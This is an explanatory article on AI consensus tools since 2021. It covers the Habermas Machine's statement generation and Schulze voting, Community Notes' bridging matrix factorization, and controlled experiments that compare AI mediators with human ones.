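# AI tools for consensus-finding and collective deliberation since 2021

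## The 2021 hope for better decisions, and the tools that followed

AI tools for consensus-finding use machine learning to help a group work out what its members can agree on. In some, a language model (a machine-learning system that learns from large amounts of text to write, summarize and classify text) takes in the members' opinions and drafts a short group statement that most of them might accept. The best known of these is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Other tools sort text that people have already written, and favour items approved by people who usually disagree with one another. The best known of these is Community Notes, on the social media platform X. Since 2025, AI systems have also written fact-checks of social media posts, which volunteers then rate.

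In September 2021, when there was little work on AI tools for consensus-finding and collective deliberation, four machine-learning researchers published a safety agenda saying they hoped machine learning would help institutions make better decisions. Their hope is a useful standard for judging the tools that came later, although the researchers had other tools in mind.

### What the 2021 agenda asked for

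*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out four problems for technical researchers. Three concern the machine-learning systems themselves: whether they withstand attacks and rare events, whether people can detect their faults, and whether they pursue the right goals. The fourth, "systemic safety", concerns the setting in which people run these systems. The paper gives two examples, cybersecurity and the quality of institutional decisions, and describes its approach to decisions as speculative.

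They included it because a reliable machine does not protect anyone from a bad decision by the people in charge of it. Their example was nuclear weapons, which were a dependable technology, but misunderstanding and political turbulence still led to several close calls during the Cold War. They thought that the most important decisions come in crises, and that, as militaries turn machine learning into weapons, future crises could be just as dangerous. So the users they had in mind were political leaders and military command centres, working under great uncertainty while events moved quickly.

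They made two requests for these users. One was for better forecasting. Human forecasters already assign probabilities to geopolitical, epidemiological and industrial events months or years ahead, and are scored on correctness and calibration (events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time). A machine-learning system might draw on more information, work faster and be free of partisan bias. Researchers could test one by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

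The other request was for systems that raise "crucial considerations", meaning questions and factors that a decision-maker ought to consider. Such a system might identify a risk that nobody had thought of, whereas forecasting refines the estimate of a risk already defined. It might also supply similar past cases and base rates (how often an outcome occurs in similar cases). The authors suggested that it could eventually identify stakeholders, propose options and note trade-offs. They hoped all this would make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely.

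Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that users might rely too heavily on an accurate forecasting tool, and that careless presentation of its forecasts might encourage them to take risks. Elsewhere in the agenda, they argued more broadly that people who cannot tell when to override a model may defer to it and give up too much control. That concern also applies to a system that summarizes public opinion for a minister who has no time to read the opinions.

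The requests did not include tools for finding agreement. The closest passage is one sentence in the introduction to the systemic safety section, which says that using machine learning to facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area". It cites *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which called for AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. That paper lists "algorithms for group decision-making" among useful tools, alongside language translation and reputation systems, and mentions Polis, an online platform where people submit short opinions and vote on those of others. But its main example of AI helping people find common ground is machine translation. The paper also raises a problem that the later tools would have to face: machine learning might produce a better-performing method of collective choice that nobody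 can follow, and people may value elections partly because they are simple and transparent.

Consensus tools should therefore not be judged as if the agenda had proposed them. The agenda was mostly about a few officials who need to know what will happen and what they have missed, while consensus tools usually deal with many citizens who disagree about what should be done. People can also check a forecast against what happens, but they have no such test for a group statement. Consensus tools could plausibly still improve decisions, since an institution may choose better if it knows what people could accept and why some of them object, but that claim needs its own evidence.

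### Deliberation and common ground

The tools owe more to an older tradition of deliberation in political theory and practice. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and weigh the reasons of others before they reach a group view or decision. An opinion poll, by contrast, records people's views whether or not they have thought about the question.

The usual way to organize deliberation for public policy is a citizens' assembly. The OECD, which advises its member countries on policy, describes the participants as a broadly representative group selected at random by "civic lottery". According to its *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*, participants first hear from experts and stakeholders, then weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators and write recommendations in their own words. The public authority responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons.

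The political scientist James Fishkin (2019) recounts in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that the Athenians did something similar after the disasters of the Peloponnesian War. About 6,000 citizens could meet in the Assembly and pass decrees, but after the reforms a decree became law only if a random sample of citizens spent a day hearing the arguments on both sides and then approved it. The reformers wanted to stop skilled speakers from goading the Assembly into hasty actions, including wars, a worry similar to the one in the 2021 agenda. Fishkin adds that the method can also work for a large country, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the sample's size and hardly at all on the population's.

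People's answers to a quick survey can differ greatly from what they think after a long weekend of deliberation. Fishkin's format, the Deliberative Poll, surveys a random sample, holds small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and then surveys the same people again. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, describes a 2011 poll on Japan's pensions. Support for switching to individual investment funds fell from 69% of participants before the discussions to 29% afterwards. Many had come to prefer a higher consumption tax to shore up the existing system, and the government's eventual policy followed the same logic. Fishkin invented the format, so his account is not independent, and it does not establish that the poll caused the policy.

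"Common ground" has a narrower meaning than agreement. It consists of the propositions that members of a group accept for the purposes of their discussion, even if some of them do not believe them. Each member must also accept that the others accept them, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty sends Fred and Barney separate emails to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know it, but neither knows that the other knows. If she writes to them jointly, it becomes common ground. Consensus is a stronger condition. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) defines it as agreement by a large fraction of a group about a topic or a course of action. It may be common ground among neighbours that the crossing outside the school is dangerous,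 even if they have no consensus on what to do about it. Research on AI tools often fails to distinguish the two, so it helps to check which one an experiment measured.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) points out that citizens' assemblies are expensive and slow, and can include only a limited number of people. Some voices get more of a hearing than others, and some participants take extreme positions to increase their influence. Past research finds that assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarized, and can lead to better or worse decisions. An AI tool that perfectly reproduced a citizens' assembly at a fraction of the cost would have the same uncertain effect on decisions.

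Slowness can be a serious problem in itself. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the rules for allocating donor kidneys in the United States. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised the new ten-variable formula, but the process that produced it, which included repeated public consultations with patients, doctors and other affected people, took 20 years.

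### The trilemma

Fishkin explains the difficulty of doing better as a "trilemma" among three democratic principles: political equality, which means that everyone's views count the same; participation, which means that most of the population takes part; and deliberation. He argues that familiar institutions that secure any two of these will usually fail to secure the third.

Suppose a town of 50,000 people has to decide whether to close its high street to cars. The council could hold a referendum. Everyone can take part and every vote counts the same, but a resident whose vote will almost certainly not change the result has little reason to spend an evening reading traffic studies. The council could instead hold a series of open meetings, with as much discussion as anyone wants, but shopkeepers and cycling campaigners will probably come in large numbers and people who work nights will not.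 Or it could choose 100 residents at random and give them a weekend with the evidence. Everyone has an equal chance of being chosen and the panel deliberates properly, but the other 49,900 residents take no part.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such a panel any power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to conclusions they may not share. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind if the panel's reasons are clear, and that any government that consults the public has to choose between considered and unconsidered opinions. But he accepts that a panel is only a second-best solution.

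The trilemma is a claim about how existing institutions work, not a mathematical impossibility. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed escaping it with a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in local gatherings. Critics thought this utopian because of the cost. Holding the discussions online would be cheaper, and by 2020 Fishkin was working with a Stanford engineering team on an automated moderator for very large numbers of small groups. He wrote that the moderator's merits still needed testing in controlled experiments.

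Language models might offer another way out. A model might be able to read 50,000 paragraphs about the high street and write a fair summary that answers the main objections, which no one person could do. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could in principle work for very large groups, but their main evidence comes from groups of about five. There is also some doubt whether people who write to a machine in private, and never talk to one another, are deliberating in the full sense.

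### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

The first of the tools slightly predates the 2021 agenda. In January 2021 Twitter, now X, started a pilot in the United States called Birdwatch, in which users wrote notes to add context to posts they thought misleading and rated one another's notes. According to Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation*, the notes would at first appear only on a separate site. The company aimed eventually to show them on the posts themselves when "a broad and diverse set of contributors" agreed on them. Twitter named manipulation and domination by a simple majority as problems to solve. People wrote all the notes, and an algorithm selected those supported by raters who normally disagree, an approach now known as bridging-based ranking. Birdwatch became Community Notes in November 2022.

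In the same month, DeepMind researchers published their first consensus model. Bakker and colleagues asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on political questions, and trained a language model to draft statements that the group would approve of. One question was whether to lower the speed limit. Two of the three participants thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits and better enforcement in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The model drafted a statement that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near schools, and that people should learn how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included the third participant's concern about pollution but left out the demand for lower limits. Nearly every system of this kind raises the question of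 whether such a result is a fair compromise or a loss for the participant whose demand was dropped.

In October 2024, Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they tested in experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK. It drafts group statements from participants' opinions and revises them after participants criticize the first version. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The experiments included a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

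X then brought language models into Community Notes. It admitted the first AI note writer on September 2, 2025, though human contributors' ratings still determined which notes everyone saw. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which the language model Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached all users in June 2026.

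### Three tests

To connect these tools to the hope of 2021, one has to ask three questions about each of them.

A group's approval of a statement is only partial evidence that the statement gives decision-makers better information, since people may approve of a statement because it is too vague to object to. It matters more whether the statement reflects what the group's members think, including dissenters, and whether any factual claims in it are true.

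Institutions may not use a system that does well in an experiment. A council or ministry may never adopt it, or may collect the results and ignore them. It helps when authorities answer each recommendation of a citizens' assembly in writing, because this leaves a record that outsiders can check.

Whether decisions improve is by far the hardest question to answer. In the Japanese pension case, officials had the information and the policy was in line with it, but nobody can observe how pensioners would have fared under the rejected scheme. Stronger evidence would come from comparing many similar decisions, some made with the tool and some without, on a measure of success that the researchers chose in advance.

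## How the algorithms define and compute agreement

Anyone who builds a consensus tool has to choose a definition of agreement, and the choice affects whose views the result reflects. For example, the statement with the highest average score in a group can still be intolerable to two out of five members, while another statement has a lower average but no real opponents. Either could count as what the group agrees on. The Habermas Machine holds a ranked-choice election among statements written by a language model. Community Notes uses a statistical model that discounts a rater's approval if their past ratings would have predicted it.

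### The Habermas Machine, step by step

In the experiments of Tessler and colleagues, participants, usually in groups of five, began by privately writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to privatize the National Health Service. They had five minutes, and their paragraphs averaged 65 words. Most people gave both a position and a reason for it. The researchers compare the system to a "caucus mediator", who meets each party separately and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

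A language model reads all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, which differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 essay gives the example of 32 statements. The researchers had fine-tuned this model, training it further on statements that earlier participants had rated as high-quality.

A second language model, the personalized reward model, takes one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. If a resident of the town in the earlier example writes that she wants the high street closed to cars because her son has asthma, the model estimates how much she would agree with a statement that proposes closing it only at weekends. It learns from people who wrote an opinion and then judged several statements. For the 2022 predecessor, Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate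 six statements from 1 to 7. They used the ratings to compare the statements in pairs, dropped the ties, and trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the participant preferred. The statement-writing model had written some of the six without seeing that participant's opinion, so the training data also included ratings of statements that didn't take the rater's opinion into account.

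With five participants and 32 candidate statements, the reward model makes 160 predictions. The system ranks the candidates by each person's predicted scores and combines the five rankings by the Schulze method, a rule for ranked-choice elections, before any participant sees a statement.

The participants then rank a few of the statements, and the same rule picks the winner from their real rankings. Each participant writes a short private critique of the winning statement. The language model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write a new batch of candidates. After another simulated election and another real one, participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. It could include more rounds of critiques, but the experiments used only one.

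Participants can correct the model's mistakes through their real votes and critiques, but only among the candidate statements that the simulated election selected. If the reward model wrongly predicts what someone would accept, that person may never see the statement they would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions.

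When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Their reward model was small and rather old, but it outperformed a large general-purpose model because they had trained it on people's preferences.

### Choosing the winning statement

Suppose five residents score three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statement A proposes closing the high street to cars, B proposes closing it only at weekends, and C proposes leaving it open. Three residents want it closed and two do not.

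| Statement | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close it | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| B: close it at weekends | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| C: leave it open | 1 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

Statement A has the highest total, but B wins if the aim is to protect whoever is least happy with the result, since nobody scores it below 4.

Economists use the term "social welfare function" for a formula that turns individual levels of satisfaction into one number for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of these functions with a single adjustable setting, α, which controls how much the formula favours equality:

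W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u₁ is the first person's predicted agreement with a statement, u₂ is the second person's, and so on for all n people. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. The averages are 4.6 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.4 for C. As α rises, low scores pull the result down more, and as α approaches infinity only the lowest score counts. This is the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for choosing whatever is best for the worst-off member of a group. At α = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the nth root of the product of everyone's scores replaces it. This is the Bernoulli-Nash rule, and it gives about 3.2 for A, 4.0 for B and 2.2 for C. B overtakes A when α is a little below 0.5, so a mild preference for equality is enough to change the winner in this example.

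Bakker and colleagues compared the rules on real groups and found that the choice made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the strongest dissenter. A likely reason is that the language model was already writing compromises. The rules pick different winners only if the candidates include something like A, which most people love and the rest hate. If all 16 candidates in a batch resemble B, every rule will pick some version of B. The choice of rule could still matter with a more varied set of candidates.

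The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues explain that welfare functions rely on the questionable assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly, and that they may reward people who exaggerate. Suppose one of the two opponents writes so furiously that the reward model predicts a score of −5 for A instead of 1. A's total falls from 23 to 17, and B wins with 20. But that opponent's ranking is still C, B, A, so a rule that uses only rankings gives the same result as before. The drawback is that sincere strong feelings have no effect either.

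The Schulze method starts by comparing the statements two at a time. Three of the five residents prefer A to both B and C, so A wins, even though the other two gave it the lowest possible score. Suppose one of the three thinks about the shops' deliveries and now ranks B first and A second. B then beats both A and C by three to two and wins. The compromise won only because a supporter of A changed her ranking, and how strongly the two opponents disliked A had no effect.

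Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that among nine people, four rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by also counting indirect victories, which are chains in which each statement beats the next. A chain's strength is the number of people on the winning side of its narrowest victory. A's chain to C through B has a strength of six, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of five. A's direct victory over B has a strength of six, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of five, so A wins.

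Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that is "independent of clones". Clones are statements so alike that every participant ranks them next to one another. Under such a rule, adding or removing copies of an idea does not change whether that idea wins. A language model that writes dozens of statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce a lot of near-copies, so many simpler rules would give erratic results.

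For example, suppose the model writes three versions of A and the rule counts only first choices. If each of A's three supporters likes a different version best, each version gets one vote and C wins with two, although most of the group ranks C last.

A near-copy of a statement can also help that statement win. Suppose the rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. In the original example, A gets 6 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4. Now suppose the model adds a clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. With four statements, first place is worth three points, second two, third one and fourth none. B now beats A by 10 points to 9, only because the near-copy was added. Under the Schulze method, A still wins because it beats every other statement by three to two.

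This property does not help an idea that the model leaves out altogether. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative.

The Schulze method also needs a complete ranking from everyone, which is awkward if new statements can arrive at any time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users and any agent can add a statement. The platform inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking. Until the agents revise those rankings, the winner may depend on preferences that nobody has expressed.

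Rankings also do not measure whether people find the winner acceptable. The election produces a winner even if five people dislike all the candidate statements. For this reason, participants in the experiments also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest finding agreement in layers. A thousand residents could be split into 100 groups of ten. The system would find a statement for each group, then one for each cluster of ten groups, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. But layers can exaggerate a faction's support. If six out of ten is enough to decide the outcome at each level, then in the worst case 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result (six people in each of six groups, in each of six clusters).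 Assigning people to groups at random would make this very unlikely, but Tessler and colleagues say the approach still needs testing.

### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes volunteers choose which notes to rate, so raters from one political side may outnumber those from the other.

At first, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier research that found this rule vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Twitter replaced the rule on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

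The new algorithm tries to predict every rating, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The formula is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of rater u, or how readily that person rates notes as helpful. The term i_n is the helpfulness of note n after allowing for everything else in the formula, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

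The algorithm estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. This technique, matrix factorization, is standard in recommender systems, which use it to show people more of what they already like. Community Notes instead uses the product of the two factors to work out how much of a note's approval comes from its own side, and leaves that out of the score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

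In the 2022 version, a note was labelled Helpful if i_n was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if i_n was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the basic criterion as i_n above 0.4 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note must be helpful enough and not too one-sided. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, report that the deployed system still has this limit on f_n. It also uses additional models for particular topics and groups and requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, so the two thresholds only approximate the full rules.

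A simplified example shows how this differs from majority voting. Take 100 raters of average leniency, so that i_u = 0 for all of them, and let μ = 0.2. Ninety of them are at +1 on the line and ten are at −1. All 90 raters in the large camp find a partisan note helpful, and all ten in the small camp find it unhelpful. To reproduce these ratings, the formula has to satisfy two equations:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

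0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The note's average rating is 0.90, but its score is below 0.40 and its factor is at the limit, so X does not publish it.

Another note has broader appeal. In each camp, 80% of the raters find it helpful and 20% do not, so its average rating is 0.80 in both. The solution is i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0, and X publishes the note. The old rule, which required 84% support, would have reversed both decisions, because the partisan note has 90% support and this one has 80%.

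In this example, i_n is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus μ. Camp size makes no difference, so the ten raters together have as much influence as the 90. If three of the ten had rated the partisan note helpful, it would have had a score of 0.45 and a factor of 0.35, and X would have published it even though the other seven rejected it. With these numbers, the "support from both sides" that accounts of Community Notes often describe means some support from the smaller camp, but much less than a majority.

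### How the algorithm handles sparse ratings

In the early pilot the typical note had only four ratings, and with so little data a model can easily fit random variation instead of a real pattern. The algorithm therefore applies regularization, a penalty on large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of μ and of each i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The algorithm searches for the values that minimize the sum of the prediction errors and the penalties.

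The penalty reduces the scores of notes with few ratings. Goyal and colleagues show that, with everything else held fixed, i_n is the sum of a note's adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty. An adjusted rating is the rating minus the rater's leniency, the effect of viewpoint and μ. Suppose a note's adjusted ratings average 0.41. With 100 ratings, its score is 41 / 100.15, or about 0.409, which is high enough for publication. With five ratings, it is 2.05 / 5.15, or about 0.398, which is just too low.

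The difference between the two penalties has a much larger effect. Suppose only the camp at +1 has rated a note, and everyone in it said "helpful". These ratings fit equally well whether the note is really helpful or just appeals to that camp. But the penalty on viewpoint is five times smaller, so the algorithm attributes about five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint. With μ = 0.2 as before, f_n is about 0.67 and i_n about 0.13. The score is almost the same with ninety such ratings as with five. Wojcik and colleagues chose these settings because they thought it worse to publish a poor note than to miss a good one.

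Regularization also pulls the estimated positions of new raters towards zero, so the algorithm treats them as neutral until they have rated more notes. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability, because it keeps the estimates stable but gives supposedly neutral raters a lot of influence over a note's score.

The 2022 version of the algorithm ran the whole calculation twice. After the first run, it gave each note a provisional label and checked how often each rater's early ratings had matched the labels. It then repeated the calculation without raters who had matched less than 66% of the time or contributors who had written too many unhelpful notes. These exclusions removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filter was meant to exclude very low-quality users, but because it measured agreement with the provisional labels, it could also exclude careful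 raters with unusual views.

Raters who pass the filter all count equally towards a note's score. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings are more consistent with the scores computed from everyone's ratings. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. This could speed up publication, but a rater's influence would depend even more on agreeing with other raters.

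Some evidence suggests that bridging scores measure broad appeal. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter showed notes to a sample of users who were not contributors. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes the simpler rules chose, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. This wave of the survey covered only 38 notes.

Bertani and colleagues examined whether the 2022 switch from majority rule to bridging had also changed the raters. They compared matched samples from before and after the switch, covering 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors' estimated positions were less sharply divided into two camps after the switch, even among people active in both periods. However, the share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%, and bridging gave a definite label to a smaller share of notes than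 majority rule had. Outside evaluators rated the later notes higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other changes on the platform could have caused these shifts.

### One line of disagreement, or two?

The formula uses only a single line to describe how raters disagree. But two people with the same party politics can differ greatly in how much they trust public health agencies. If both approve of a note about vaccines, the algorithm doesn't count this as agreement between people who differ, because it has put them at the same point on the line.

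Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because they had little data. Adding a second reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, but they expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. X still uses one, and Goyal and colleagues defend this choice. They write that a single dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in how members of the US Congress vote, and that most Community Notes raters have rated fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra dimensions might just fit noise.

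Andreou and Sirivianos are less convinced by evidence from legislatures. They cite research showing that when parties are strongly polarized, votes line up along the party split even if legislators disagree about several separate issues. They tested the assumption on X's public data by fitting the model with zero to three lines and using it to predict ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.377 with no line and 0.309 with one. A second line clearly improved the predictions, reducing the error to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289.

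The second line is harder to interpret. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first as left-right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest out on it. To check whether the second line reflected only the notes' subject matter, they estimated raters' positions without the ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes, then predicted how the same people would rate those notes. The second line improved these predictions more than the first did. Raters therefore seem to differ in some lasting way that left-right politics does not explain, although the test could not confirm that the difference is trust in institutions. Bertani and colleagues warn that even the first line is not a direct measure of political ideology, because the algorithm infers it only from ratings.

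Notes that show the second kind of disagreement are much less likely to be published. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters along the political line, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

The unpublished notes have an i_n that is just as low in the model with two lines, so X still would not publish them under its current rule. The larger model adds information about who supports them, but someone would have to decide how to use it. X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either one, which would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open, and more data could not settle it, because it depends on which disagreements a note ought to bridge.

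### Polis and generative social choice

Polis also uses votes, grouping people who vote alike on one another's short statements. As Wojcik and colleagues describe it, Polis then highlights statements that have support across the groups. A statement with 70% approval in each of two groups would be a better candidate for common ground than one with 95% in one group and 10% in the other. The groups are easy to understand, but forming them requires assumptions about where one ends and the next begins. Community Notes avoids these assumptions by placing raters on a continuous line. Polis maps where people agree and disagree but does not draft a compromise, so if no resident proposes weekend closures, the votes cannot show that most residents would accept them. Tessler and colleagues note that such platforms make little use of what the statements mean or the reasons behind them.

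Generative social choice selects a slate, or set, of statements instead of a single one. Low and colleagues credit Fish and colleagues (2025) with a theoretical basis for choosing a slate that represents people's free-form opinions in proportion, with guarantees of representation, much as proportional elections do for a parliament. If a slate has five statements and a fifth of the residents share a view that nobody else holds, one of the five should express it. For the high street, a slate could include both the case for closing it and the case for leaving it open. That would give a council a more complete account of what residents think, but the council would still have to find the compromise itself.

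### Truth and good policy

None of these methods checks whether a statement is true or a policy is wise. Tessler and colleagues say they designed the Habermas Machine to prioritize combining opinions fairly over assessing their substance. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model for factual accuracy. They read through its statements and found them broadly accurate, but warned that some could be misleading or false. If all five residents wrongly believe that a bypass will open next year, a statement based on that belief could win unanimous approval.

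Community Notes comes closer, because partisan feeling is a common reason for misjudging a note and the formula removes some of its influence, but it cannot correct a mistake that both camps make. A note's i_n rises when raters approve of it more than their viewpoints would explain, whether the note is correct or only sounds correct. An accurate note that one camp refuses to accept may never reach 0.40. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a note. In the Twitter survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. That is a good result if the notes were right, but persuasive notes that were wrong could have had the same effect.

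Whether a policy is wise depends on facts that may not be in anyone's opinion or rating. Closing the high street might send traffic past a primary school, and residents cannot find that out by ranking statements. A citizens' assembly would hear from a traffic engineer before making recommendations. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a language model could help inform participants by drawing on information that people have checked in advance or by helping participants challenge one another's factual claims. The model would also make errors, and a high approval rating for the final statement would not reveal them.

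## Controlled experiments: groups with an AI mediator

Most experiments on AI mediators have measured approval and how far people's opinions moved. Only a few have given groups a problem with a correct answer, and these come closest to testing whether AI help leads to better decisions.

The early work was narrow in scope. Bakker and colleagues did not compare their 2022 model with human mediators. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues tested a model that suggested more even-tempered wording for people's messages in online political chats, and reported that the conversations improved. Their model helped individuals express themselves but did not draft anything for the group.

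Tessler and colleagues published much more thorough experiments in 2024. They preregistered their main analyses and tested the Habermas Machine in seven experiments between January and August 2023. Of the 5,734 participants, 2,473 supplied the system's training data. The system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model now several generations old, so the results may understate what a current model could do.

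### Against human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of about six (439 participants) and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training in writing good group statements and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best, up to about half their base pay in total. In each round, the other members read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

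The machine's lead was unlikely to be chance, but it was modest, since the human mediator won 44 of every 100 contests. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. Length could explain part of this, because the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, and length affected the ratings. The machine kept its lead in endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

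A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. They also thought the statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to be just the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the detailed results support this only in the sense that its statements seemed less like the writer's own opinion.

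The human mediators were at some disadvantage because they were ordinary participants, not professionals, and each wrote a single statement, while the machine generated 16 candidates and chose among them by its simulated election. The experiment also had no critique round, so it compared first drafts. A professional mediator usually asks questions and responds to objections, and might have done much better with the chance to do so. The machine's advantage in speed is clearer, since it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

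### Did the critiques help?

Three more sets of participants (1,692 people in 349 groups) went through the full procedure. In the final choice, participants chose the revised statement over the original winner 68% of the time in the first set, 64% in the second and 66% in the third.

People may have preferred the revised statement for reasons unrelated to its content. It came last, and they may have wanted to believe that their effort in criticizing the earlier statement was worthwhile. To check this, Tessler and colleagues recruited 245 more people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the critiques did improve the statements in the participants' judgment.

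### How the researchers measured division

Members of a group can all approve of a statement without moving any closer to each other on the issue. Tessler and colleagues therefore also asked participants, before and after the discussions, how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

The researchers turned these answers into an index of group agreement, which is the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. Suppose three of five residents support closing the high street to cars and two oppose it. The index is 60 − 40 = 20. If one opponent becomes neutral, it rises to 60 − 20 = 40, and if she becomes a supporter instead, it rises to 80 − 20 = 60. The index is 100 when everyone is on the same side and zero when the two sides are equal in size.

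The index doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If the three supporters soften from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" and the two opponents soften from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", the group is less divided, but the index stays at 20. But if one person moves two steps, from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", the index can rise by 40 points.

The index rose by about eight percentage points on average after AI mediation, with estimates of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 for the three sets of participants. In groups of five, an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one opponent turning neutral in two of every five groups, with nothing else changing. The share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, and by similar amounts in the other two.

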